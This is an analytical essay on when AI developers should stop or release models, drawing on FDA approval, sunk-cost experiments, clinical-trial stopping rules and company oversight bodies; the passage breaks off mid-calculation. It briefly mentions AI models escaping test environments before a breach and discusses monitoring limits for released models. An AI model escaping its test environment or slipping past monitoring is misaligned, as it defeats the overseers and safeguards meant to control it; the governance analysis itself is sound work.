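In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would fit the most advanced AI models poorly. The product is hard to define exactly, many companies and users share responsibility for what it does, and the harms are deeply uncertain and can spread from one person to another. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval for AI, but thought that regulators should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

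*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic. It points out that only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and all do so in much the same way, so a regulator would have a manageable number of products to examine. It proposes a scheme modelled on aircraft certification. The regulator would authorise training, agree on safety requirements and experiments with the developer during training, and check the results before release. Approval would come with conditions for deployment and required safety measures afterwards. The paper accepts that nobody yet has a complete list of safety requirements or reliable experiments for each of them, and that a threshold based on computing power might cover safe models.

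That lack of reliable experiments is a problem for any scheme based on promised evidence. Makena's early result was a stand-in for healthier babies, and researchers could later check the babies' health directly. A hacking test is a stand-in for real attacks, but no AI developer can run a trial that gives the model to some criminals and withholds it from others. The promised evidence would usually have to be another stand-in, such as the same test with a much larger computing budget, together with records of attempted misuse. That evidence would be less decisive than a good drug trial. But a developer can repeat a hacking test in days or weeks, so it has far less excuse than a drug company for being years late.

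An AI regulator also has less time, because a new model may be widely used within days and out of date within a year. The European interval of one year would therefore be too long. A regulator could allow a release on the basis of small-budget tests and require large-budget results within 30 days. If the results did not arrive, the model's riskiest functions would switch off.

The second difficulty is that a model, unlike a drug, keeps changing after release. Change control plans were designed for this, but they work best for a device with a narrow purpose, where a single score can show whether an update is acceptable. No such score exists for a model that writes essays, gives medical advice and finds security flaws. A plan could still sort changes by the danger they might add. It might allow a developer to add languages after a standard set of tests, but require a new decision before the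 developer lets the model run programs unattended for days.

Drugs and AI also differ in who is harmed. A patient usually takes both the risk and the benefit of a drug, with advice from a doctor, so the families' willingness to accept the risks of Elevidys deserved weight. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients there have not agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from the model. A developer therefore can't justify a dangerous release by pointing to users who accept the risk. Drugs can also harm people who don't take them, since overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect others, but this kind of harm is small for most drugs and makes up nearly all of the harm from the most dangerous AI capabilities.

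The victim of a cyberattack seldom knows whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model, whereas a patient with liver failure can tell a doctor which drugs they have taken. AI regulators therefore cannot rely on reports from victims, so a developer's own records of use matter more than a drug company's do. Restricted-use programmes transfer better to AI, because a developer that runs its model as an online service can check who its users are, much as a certified pharmacy does. Anthropic, for example, decided to keep Mythos 5 for vetted users.

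Finally, a hosted model is much easier to recall than a drug, while published weights are much harder. When the FDA withdrew Makena, some stock was already in the supply chain. That stock would eventually run out or expire, but copies of a model never do. A promise of later evidence therefore does little to justify releasing weights, because nobody could act on a bad result. A hosted model can be switched off within hours, so the delay would come mainly from hearings and appeals. Makena's manufacturer kept selling the drug for two and a half years after the FDA proposed withdrawing it. A law that gave AI developers the same right would remove much of the advantage of being able to switch a model off. A better rule would let the regulator suspend a model first and hear the appeal quickly afterwards, but would require it to restore the model promptly if the regulator's evidence did not hold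 up.

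## Do sunk costs lead organisations to continue projects they should stop?

Sunk costs probably do lead organisations to continue projects they should stop, but the effect seems modest. In experiments, people sometimes keep spending on a project because they have already spent a lot on it, although replications have weakened some of the best-known results. Evidence from real organisations comes mainly from drug companies, which are slightly less likely to stop a project after an accidental delay has made it more expensive. Nobody has measured the effect at AI developers.

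### Responsibility for an earlier choice

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked 240 undergraduates to make investment decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of its two divisions should receive $10 million. The others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. Staw then showed everyone five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined further, or the reverse. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the divisions.

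Students gave more money to the previously chosen division if they had chosen it themselves, and also if it had done badly. Bad results increased funding most among students who had made the original choice. Staw attributed this to self-justification, since putting in more money lets people avoid admitting that they made a mistake.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 adults and nearly identical materials. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division chosen earlier.

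| Results of the earlier choice | Participant's own choice | Someone else's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Bad | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

Responsibility had almost as large an effect as in Staw's study. But participants gave less money after bad results, whereas Staw's had given more, and the effect of responsibility was no larger after a failure than after a success. Białek and colleagues (2021) ran another replication with 365 people and found no escalation. Their participants put more money into the more promising projects.

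Even the effect of responsibility may not reflect a mistake. People who choose a division presumably think it is the better one, while people who inherit somebody else's choice may have preferred the other division. Someone with good reasons for a choice can reasonably keep some faith in it after a bad report.

Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, ran an experiment much closer to a deployment gate. He took 285 business people from executive MBA programmes through three successive go/no-go decisions on an imaginary new product. All received the same discouraging forecasts. Those responsible for starting the project were generally more willing to continue, as were those who believed the product was highly innovative. Willingness to continue generally fell from one gate to the next as the bad news accumulated, but the effect of responsibility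 did not fade. Participants responded to evidence, but those who had started the project needed more of it to stop. Responsibility for starting a project and belief that it is highly innovative are both common at AI developers, where the leaders who approve a release have usually also approved the model's training.

### Money already spent

Staw varied who had made the first decision, while Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied how much money had already been spent. They asked students to imagine running an aircraft company that was spending $10 million to develop a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10 percent of the money to finish. Other students read that the company had spent nothing and that an employee had suggested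 using its last $1 million of research funds to develop such a plane. Only 10 of these 60 students would spend the money.

However, $1 million would get one group a $10 million plane and the other a plane that cost a tenth as much. Arkes and Blumer recognised this and repeated the second version with a price of $10 million, and again ten of 60 students agreed. But those students had to pay ten times as much as the group with the nearly finished plane. Anyone who expected a finished plane to earn $3 million should pay $1 million to complete it but not $10 million to build it from nothing. With a better plane already on sale, even $3 million looks optimistic, so sunk costs probably explain many of the decisions to finish the plane, though the experiment cannot show how many.

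Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups of students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already spent $9 million put it at 41 percent on average, and those who had spent nothing put it at 34 percent. If past spending makes people more hopeful, it can influence a gate decision through the forecasts staff bring to the meeting, even if nobody mentions the money.

Two of their other experiments are easier to interpret. In one, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip, then discovered that both were on the same weekend. They could not return or resell either ticket, and they expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more, yet 33 of the 61 students chose the expensive one. In the other, real customers bought season tickets at a university theatre, and the seller randomly gave some of them a $2 or $7 discount. During the first half of the season,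 people who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. The difference disappeared in the second half. The final sample was small, at 54 people, and oddly, the $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one.

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 results from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect. They separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about investing more in an unfinished project. Decisions at a deployment gate are of the second kind. The effect weakens over time for the first kind, and training in economics did not reliably protect people from it in either.

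Some of the studies Roth and colleagues reviewed found no sunk cost effect. Households in Zambia that paid more for a water purification product did not use it more, and most players of a computerised treasure hunt ignored what they had spent to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging. The effect tends to be stronger among students and young people, so the classic experiments may exaggerate how much it influences experienced executives.

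The sunk cost effect may arise partly because people don't want to seem wasteful. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three earlier experiments on this idea with 659 people. Two of the three results held, but with smaller effects than in the original experiments.

### Delayed drug trials

Companies might avoid the sunk-cost mistake that students make in questionnaires, because they have analysts and budgets and lose real money when they choose badly. This is hard to check because companies spend the most on the projects they believe in, and they would continue those projects anyway. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) therefore looked for unplanned spending.

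The study covered 11,228 drug projects that US-based companies began between 1985 and 2019. Each had completed a phase I or phase II trial and met its goals, so the company could choose whether to go on to the next phase. Companies stopped 31 percent of these projects.

A company has to give an expected completion date when it registers a trial, and Guenzel and Liu measured how much later each trial finished. The average delay was almost a year, though half the trials were no more than three months late. Delays are expensive because the company has to pay staff and monitor patients for longer. When the delay was one standard deviation longer, the share of projects that companies stopped fell by 4.4 percentage points, from 31 to about 27 percent. A three-month delay reduced it by only 0.6 points.

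Some delays have causes that would also affect the decision to continue. A company enthusiastic about a drug, for instance, might extend a trial to recruit more patients and then continue the project out of the same enthusiasm. To avoid this problem, Guenzel and Liu used delays caused by crowding at trial sites. A hospital can run only so many trials at once, so when other trials start in the area, it takes longer to recruit patients and get time on equipment. For each trial site, they calculated how much the number of trial patients in its postcode had grown between the start and end of the trial. They used the largest increase among a trial's sites, because the trial can't finish until the last results are in.

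Guenzel and Liu then predicted each trial's delay from crowding alone, and tested whether the predicted delay affected the company's decision. A one-standard-deviation increase in crowding lengthened the delay by almost four months. Delays caused by crowding made companies less likely to stop a project, by about as much as delays in general did. The result was the same when they measured crowding by counting only patients in trials for other diseases, so it is unlikely that excitement about one disease both filled the hospitals and made its drugs look more promising.

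The delayed drugs do not seem to have been better. They had no higher chance of approval according to an outside company's estimates, no higher expected sales and no fewer life-threatening reactions in the trial. If anything, a delay should make a drug less attractive, because it leaves less time to sell it under patent.

Money had a similar effect to time. Companies usually pay for foreign trials in local currency, so a change in exchange rates can make a trial unexpectedly expensive. When exchange rates raised the cost by one standard deviation, the share of projects that companies stopped fell by 1.75 percentage points.

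Part of the delay effect could arise because delayed trials finish later, which leaves less time for the company's decision to stop the project to appear in the data. Guenzel and Liu left out trials completed after 2020 to limit this problem, but that may not remove it entirely. The problem is less of a concern for the exchange-rate result, which does not depend on trials taking longer.

Company takeovers provide similar evidence. In some mergers, the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares, so stock market movements can change the price after the deal is binding. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) found that buyers who ended up paying more because of these movements were less likely to sell the acquired business later. An increase in this market-driven cost from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the rate of such sales by 8 to 9 percent.

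### Who persisted, and who paid for it

Among the drug companies, the effect of a delay was about twice as large when the same chief executive was in charge at the beginning and end of the trial phase. This fits Staw's theory that people persist to justify their own decisions. The evidence is a little weak, since a difference this large would appear about 6 percent of the time even if there were no real difference.

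Delays also had more effect when the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price. These executives may have worried that investors would see ending a delayed project as a sign of bad management. If so, continuing could have served the executive's interests even if it hurt the company, and would have had little to do with regret over money already spent. Guenzel and Liu found no difference between executives near retirement and younger ones with longer careers to protect, so they think psychological motives probably matter too.

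The extra projects displaced others. After a one-year delay, a company started about one fewer new drug project in the following year, compared with a median of four, and most of the missing projects were for other diseases. Some patients did benefit. For rare-disease drugs, a six-month delay raised the chance of eventual approval by 1.5 percentage points, from a little over 10 percent.

The safety results are fairly reassuring. Guenzel and Liu estimated that each month of delay led to about 1 percent more reports of side effects once a drug was on sale, but this increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The FDA had also reviewed all of these drugs, so a company's reluctance to stop could not put a drug on the market by itself. An AI developer that makes its own release decisions has no such outside review.

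All the projects in this study had met the goals of their latest trial, so the study shows more about how companies treat borderline projects than about how they respond to clear evidence of danger.

### Early gates without evidence, late gates without attention

Splitting a project into stages is supposed to keep sunk costs small. The company commits a little money at first, and commits more only if the project passes the next gate. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied this process at the phone maker Sony Ericsson and found that commitment to projects could escalate anyway.

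At the early gates, so much was uncertain that it was hard to show a project's business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then people were increasingly focused on finishing the product, which discouraged them from updating the business case. When somebody did revise it downwards, the project received more attention from the organisation, which seemed to make it less likely to end. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns at a second company.

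Suppose a team plans to release a phone in two years and expects to sell two million units. At a gate in the third month, a sceptic cannot prove the forecast wrong. In the eighteenth month, a competitor's new model makes 500,000 a more realistic figure, but the team is busy with suppliers and software faults, and reviewers at the next gate check only whether the phone will be ready on time. If someone does bring up the new figure, senior managers may look for a way to rescue the phone.

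All of this can happen even if nobody cares about money already spent. Such a company would probably benefit more from a rule requiring it to revisit its forecast on fixed dates than from teaching its managers to ignore sunk costs.

AI developers can easily fall into the same pattern. They can't test a model for dangerous capabilities before training it, so the results come in near the end of the project, when there may already be a launch date and customers waiting. The GPT-4o update, for example, was ready for release by the time OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about it.

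### Good reasons to continue

Finishing a project often makes sense even when starting it was a mistake. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million on a product that it expects to earn $150 million. After spending $90 million, it learns that the product will earn only $30 million. Stopping would leave the company with a $90 million loss, while spending the last $10 million would reduce the loss to $70 million, so it should finish. The case for stopping a project usually weakens as it nears completion because there is less left to spend, so reluctance to stop late is not by itself a sign of bias.

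An AI developer is usually in this position at the release gate. It has already paid for training, and its remaining spending may be small compared with expected revenue, so even a developer with no sunk-cost bias would strongly favour release. But the remaining costs also include possible harm to other people. If the $30 million product in the example has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 billion in damage, the expected harm is $50 million, and the company should stop even with only $10 million left to spend. A company that expects others to bear most of that damage may leave it out of the calculation.

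Gates also stop good projects. A phase II drug trial is usually small, so an effective drug can do badly in it by chance. *Do strict decision criteria hamper productivity in the pharmaceutical industry?* (2021) simulates many drug projects through phase II, phase III and sale. Its phase II trials had roughly 90 to 220 patients. Even if a drug worked as well as its developers hoped, the planned chance of missing the effect was 40 percent in the smallest trials and 10 percent in the largest. A company that sets a stricter standard for going ahead will miss more effective drugs.

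The simulations suggest that a company often gets the most value from a drug project by setting a fairly lenient standard for continuing after phase II. Requiring the usual statistical significance at the 5 percent level may end too many projects that would have succeeded. Wrongly ending a project leaves little evidence of the mistake, as does wrongly blocking a model.

A lenient standard also has drawbacks. The same paper cites an estimate that more than 800,000 patients a year may join phase III trials that fail. But a drug that wrongly passes phase II still has to get through phase III and a regulator's review. Those later checks are a good argument for leniency at an AI developer's early gates, such as the one for limited staff use, if the model is well contained and a stricter decision follows. The argument is much weaker for general release, and weaker still for publishing the weights,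 because no later gate can catch the mistake.

A project can also fail a gate because the company gave it too little money. *Get fat fast* (2010) describes how this can happen in software development, where managers tend to underestimate the work and overestimate how quickly they can build a team. If they follow the usual advice to spend little at first, the small team falls behind schedule, some people leave under the pressure, and the rest miss their deadlines. Management then concludes that the project isn't viable, though it might have succeeded with slightly more money at the start. But spending more at the start also increases the sunk cost by the next gate.

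Safety work can fail in the same way. If a developer assigns three engineers to a monitoring system that needs ten, and the system isn't ready by the release gate, managers may decide that monitoring doesn't work and release the model without it. More staff at the start might have produced a good system on time.

### What is known about AI developers

AI developers make far too few release decisions for a study of sunk costs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in drug trials, a researcher would need about 1,700 decisions with a delay and 1,700 without. The available evidence is indirect, mainly changes developers have made to their gates when powerful models were close to reaching them.

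One such change is shorter testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models. It had previously allowed months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

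Anthropic changed its security standard for AI Safety Level 3 in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 with that level's safeguards. The standard no longer required protection against theft of the model's weights by employees who already had access to systems that process them. Anthropic regarded the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was less sure, because these employees might include much of the technical staff.

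Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, the month it cleared Claude Mythos Preview for wide use by staff. Its new Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment in earlier versions to pause training if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

The timing of these changes is consistent with an effect of sunk costs, since a rule usually causes trouble only after a developer has paid for the model that might break it. But the timing could also be innocent, because people may not discover that a rule is vague or needlessly strict until they have to apply it to a real model.

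Expected revenue or competition could also explain the changes, and both concern the future rather than past spending. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and would earn $3 billion. A developer that releases it for the revenue would do the same if training had cost $10 million, whereas one that releases it to avoid wasting the $1 billion is responding to a sunk cost. Similarly, a rival can take a developer's customers regardless of past spending. OpenAI's clause about other developers and Anthropic's argument about less careful ones are both based on competition.

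A company's stated reasons for continuing a project can't establish whether sunk costs influenced the decision, because few companies would admit it and their staff may not notice it. The students in Arkes and Blumer's study became more optimistic about a plane after spending money on it. An AI company's staff might likewise sincerely overestimate a model's benefits, or underestimate its risks, after working on it for a year.

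There is also evidence that developers can set aside expensive work. OpenAI abandoned a training run in September 2026, and Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release. But neither company gave up its investment entirely, since OpenAI began a new run and Anthropic's partners could still use Mythos Preview.

On this evidence, revenue and competition probably influence AI developers more than sunk costs do. Sunk costs changed about four in 100 decisions in the drug study, even after a long delay, whereas competition appears in most of the explanations for weaker AI gates. Giving the decision to people who did not start the project may reduce the influence of sunk costs, but they will still want the revenue and fear the same rivals.

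## Which decision procedures make it easier to stop?

The two procedures with the best experimental support are having someone else set a stopping rule before the project begins and having a new decision maker take over when the bad news arrives. Giving decision makers better information helps much less.

### Remedies for a failing product launch

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested remedies in controlled experiments with senior executives, who had to decide whether to keep a new product on the market after learning that it was failing. The figures favoured dropping it, and all 20 academic experts who were given them chose to stop. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45 and 100 percent of the executives continued, depending on the condition.

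The most effective remedies for this bias were committing managers at launch to a stopping rule that somebody else had chosen, and bringing in a new person to make the second decision. Providing better information or asking managers to set their own stopping rule at launch did not greatly reduce it.

The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. Biyalogorsky and colleagues also write that 27 of the 41 managers in the 1997 control group stopped, which would mean only 34 percent continued. That is below the range they give for the study, so either one of the figures is wrong or the range leaves out the control group.

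Their experiment helps explain why better information had so little effect. They gave 142 MBA students and mid-level managers the case of a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved truck valve. Some participants made the launch decision themselves and learned that success would put them on the fast track to senior management. Others gave anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision, and then imagined working on something else for two years. Everyone then read that the valve had won a much smaller market share than expected because of an unfixable production fault. A revised forecast showed that the company would do better to drop the valve and sell the machinery.

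Of the 130 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 68 chose to continue. Those who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue, but most of this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how well each person now expected the valve to do. People who had started out optimistic gave the bad news too little weight, even when someone else had made the launch decision.

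A new decision maker may therefore help little if they already share the team's hopes. An executive who attended a year of enthusiastic meetings about a model isn't really new to it, even if a colleague approved the training. The 20 academics may have found it easy to stop partly because they had never believed in the product. An AI developer could put a reviewer in a similar position by showing them the new evidence before the original case for release.

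Self-imposed rules may fail for a similar reason, since a manager who expects success is likely to set a lenient limit or feel free to change it later. But rules from above can also fail. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 MBA students a version of the valve case. Some read that the product had to keep at least a 25 percent market share. After two years its share was 23.75 percent, so under the rule they should have dropped it, but they were more likely to continue than students who had no rule, and they saw the same results as less bad. This happened even among students who had not launched the product. Liang attributes this to students treating the limit as a target, which made 23.75 percent look like a near miss.

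This was a classroom exercise, and it tested only a narrow miss. But narrow misses are likely at an AI gate. If a developer promises to restrict a model that solves 20 of 40 hacking tasks, and the model scores 21 on a new test, staff will be tempted to blame luck and run the test again. The rule should set the number of allowed repeats beforehand, and the restriction should start automatically unless somebody outside the team lifts it. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving serious alerts works this way, because the work stops when people are unsure.

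### How clinical trials stop early

Medical researchers have used both remedies together for decades. In a large trial, an independent data monitoring committee, usually doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result, examines the data at planned intervals and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The committee can see which treatment each group received, but the company and the doctors running the trial normally can't. *Lesson 9* of Penn State's course on clinical trials warns that investigators who learn the interim results may lose their objectivity. The reviews follow a principle stated in Bakoyannis and Yiannoutsos's *Introduction to Clinical Trials*, that a trial "should not continue only by virtue of the fact that it has begun".

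The committee also has numerical limits, which the researchers set before the trial starts. These have to be stricter than the usual ones because each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and the committee compares them five times, stopping if the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 14 percent, nearly three times what the researchers intended. It would be 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵) if the five looks used separate data, but each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results are correlated. The correlation between the results at looks *j* and *k*, with *j* the earlier, is √(*j*/*k*), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth.

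Statisticians have devised several sets of limits that keep the overall chance at or close to 5 percent. Pocock's method uses the same stricter limit at every look. The Haybittle–Peto method, in the version that slides from the University of Washington (2023) describe, requires a p-value below 0.001 at the interim looks and leaves the final test almost unchanged. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments are equally good.) The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with an extremely strict limit and relaxes it as data accumulate. If *z* is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, the limit at look *k* of *K* is

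*z*ₖ = *C*√(*K*/*k*)

where *C* is about 2.04 for five looks.

| Look | O'Brien–Fleming *z* | O'Brien–Fleming p-value | Pocock p-value | Haybittle–Peto p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 0.016 | about 0.05 |

The O'Brien–Fleming limits require about the same difference in deaths at every look. In a trial with equal groups and 100 deaths between looks, the committee would stop when one group had had about 46 more deaths than the other. That means 73 deaths against 27 at the first look, and 273 against 227 at the fifth and last. A small early difference is never enough to stop the trial, and the final test is nearly as sensitive as it would be with no earlier looks.

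### Why the limits for harm are looser

Researchers often require much stronger evidence to stop a clinical trial because a treatment works than to stop it because the treatment doesn't work or does harm. *Predicting clinical trial results based on announcements of interim analyses* gives the stopping limits for a trial of 2,632 patients. At the first interim analysis, the trial would stop for success only if the one-sided p-value was below 0.00025, but it would stop for futility if the p-value in the other direction was below 0.05, a limit 200 times looser. From the third analysis on, it would stop if the new treatment was doing any worse than the alternative.

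A clinical trial needs stronger evidence to stop for success than to stop for harm. Stopping for success may change how doctors treat thousands of other patients, so the result has to be convincing. If a new treatment seems to be doing harm, the trial can stop without proving it beyond doubt, because doctors won't adopt a treatment that merely fails to help, and it would be wrong to expose more volunteers just to settle the question. This lower standard means that some good treatments will be abandoned because of bad luck early on.

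The case for continuing a trial is stronger when doctors already use the treatment widely, since weak evidence may not persuade them to stop. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a case study in the University of Washington's slides, tested drugs that many doctors were giving to people who had survived heart attacks. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The researchers stopped giving patients two of the drugs in 1989. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

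### Checking a released model every month

An AI developer that checks a released model every month faces the same problem of repeated looks. If the model is exactly as safe as expected and the developer tests each month's data separately at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent. If the developer instead tests all the data collected so far each month, the chance is about 20 percent.

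The O'Brien–Fleming limits would be a poor solution. Suppose the developer approved a model expecting it to help with ten forbidden hacking requests a month. With 12 monthly looks, the first limit would be about seven standard errors, so the developer would do nothing in the first month unless it counted about 33 incidents. But a rollback is easiest in the first month, because few customers depend on the model. Limits for a released model should be closer to a trial's limits for harm.

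The developer can set a lower limit if the first response is mild. For example, 17 incidents in a month might trigger an investigation and tighter access for new users, while 22 would trigger a rollback. If the true average is still ten a month and incidents are independent, the lower limit will cause a false alarm in about 28 percent of years, and the higher one in less than 1 percent. The lower limit would therefore lead to a few days of unnecessary investigation every three or four years, which is acceptable.

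Accumulating the data, as a trial does, can also hide a sudden change. If the model has ten incidents a month for eight months and 25 in the ninth, the total is 105 instead of the expected 90, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the ninth month alone is far above the limit, and with an average of ten incidents, a month that high would occur only about once in 20,000 months. A drug's effect is usually fairly stable, whereas a new way past a model's safeguards can spread in a day. The developer should therefore test recent data separately as well as the total.

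Such limits work only for events that the developer has anticipated and can count. The first alert before the Hugging Face breach was a single instance of strange behaviour for which nobody had set a limit, and the people who judged it also had a test to finish. A monitoring committee would have been more useful than a formula, provided that staff had to report such alerts to it immediately and it reviewed them without waiting for its next monthly meeting.

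### Weak drug projects

Monitoring committees decide about single trials, but no equivalent body decides whether a company should abandon a whole drug. Drug companies have long complained that they abandon drugs too late. Gary Cupit, then a vice-president at Novartis, said "we always cling to products a year longer than we should", according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004). The magazine put the cost of that year at about $11 million for each drug. Peck and colleagues discussed the same problem in a 2015 commentary, *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, and Subramanian, Lévesque and van de Vrande (2020), in *Pulling the Plug*, still named the failure to drop less promising projects as a key reason for the industry's falling productivity.

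Pharmaceutical Executive's sources blamed ordinary features of company life. A project needs a strong champion to get through a large company, and champions tend to become true believers. Bonuses can reward people for progress instead of accuracy. Results are often ambiguous, so someone can always propose one more study. Pressure also comes from outside. The hormone secretin had done poorly in government-sponsored trials, but thousands of autistic patients were already taking it, and the head of the biotechnology company Repligen had two autistic daughters. Repligen took it into late trials as a treatment for autism, and it failed.

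The magazine suggested appointing a "protected pessimist", somebody who can deliver bad news without being punished for it. It also suggested handing more of the work to contract research companies, because they don't profit from sales of the drug. But a contractor paid to run a trial also has a reason to keep it going. An outside evaluator that hopes for more work from an AI developer could have a similar conflict.

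After reviewing its projects from 2005 to 2010, AstraZeneca began to judge each one on the "5Rs": the right biological target, the right tissue (enough of the drug reaches the place where it has to act), the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial potential. Cook and colleagues (2014), who described the review, added that the company also needed the right culture. Morgan and colleagues (2018) reported that the share of drug candidates that got from selection to the end of phase III rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016.

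That is a big improvement, but nobody can say how much of it came from the 5Rs. AstraZeneca had no comparison group, and it reorganised its research and changed its choice of projects in the same period. It also introduced the reform after an unusually bad run, so some recovery was likely anyway. Company staff did much of the evaluation. Avoiding risky projects can also raise the success rate, even if some of them would have produced important drugs. The reform probably helped, since asking early whether a drug reaches its target should expose some failures sooner. But the experiments on product launches are better evidence about what makes people stop.

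### Who can stop a release at an AI company?

OpenAI's staff advisers and executives have usually worked with a model for months before they judge its release, so the closest thing to a new decision maker is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can overrule them. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company and can require safeguards or halt a release. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety.

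The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said that the company had not resisted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is shown, but he is describing a committee he chairs, and the public does not know which models were delayed or why.

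The committee is also weaker than a trial's monitoring committee in other ways. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. It is not known whether, before the Hugging Face breach, anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments. A trial's committee receives the full data on fixed dates, whether or not the company thinks there is a problem. A board committee that relies on executives to report problems may hear about late evidence only after the executives have decided that it matters.

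Outside assessors could reduce that dependence. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

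Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Their access may be similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, whereas METR's main power is to publish its findings. Redactions therefore matter a great deal, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report drew partly on examples that the public version left out. A request to delay publication could matter even more when the evidence is about a model already in use, because users and regulators would have little chance to act on a warning that appears a month late. A fair compromise would let the developer delay technical details that might help attackers, but not the assessor's conclusion.

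Assessors also need employees who will tell them where to look. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 for what the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

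## When is it better to release and learn than to wait?

Releasing a model to learn from its use makes sense when the developer will withdraw it if the results are bad. If withdrawal is doubtful, testing for longer or starting with few users is usually better. But some dangers appear only in use, so waiting will not reveal them.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about the environment. A government that builds on a wilderness can't restore it later, but if it waits, it can still build once it knows more about what the wilderness is worth. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that when such information is expected, an irreversible act has a further disadvantage, because it gives up the chance to use the information. The value of that chance is called quasi-option value.

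Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit less today.

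Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open while learning more, is never negative, but that the benefits of acting immediately can still outweigh it.

### A model that may be dangerous

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous capability. Each period of use brings a benefit of 10 but also causes harm of 90 if the model is dangerous. There are two periods, and whether the model is dangerous becomes known at the end of the first. On average, one period of use is worth 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 1.

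If the developer is certain to withdraw a dangerous model, it can release the model and gain 1 on average in the first period. In the second, there is a 90 percent chance that the model is safe and brings another 10. Otherwise the developer withdraws it and the second period is worth nothing. The total is

1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

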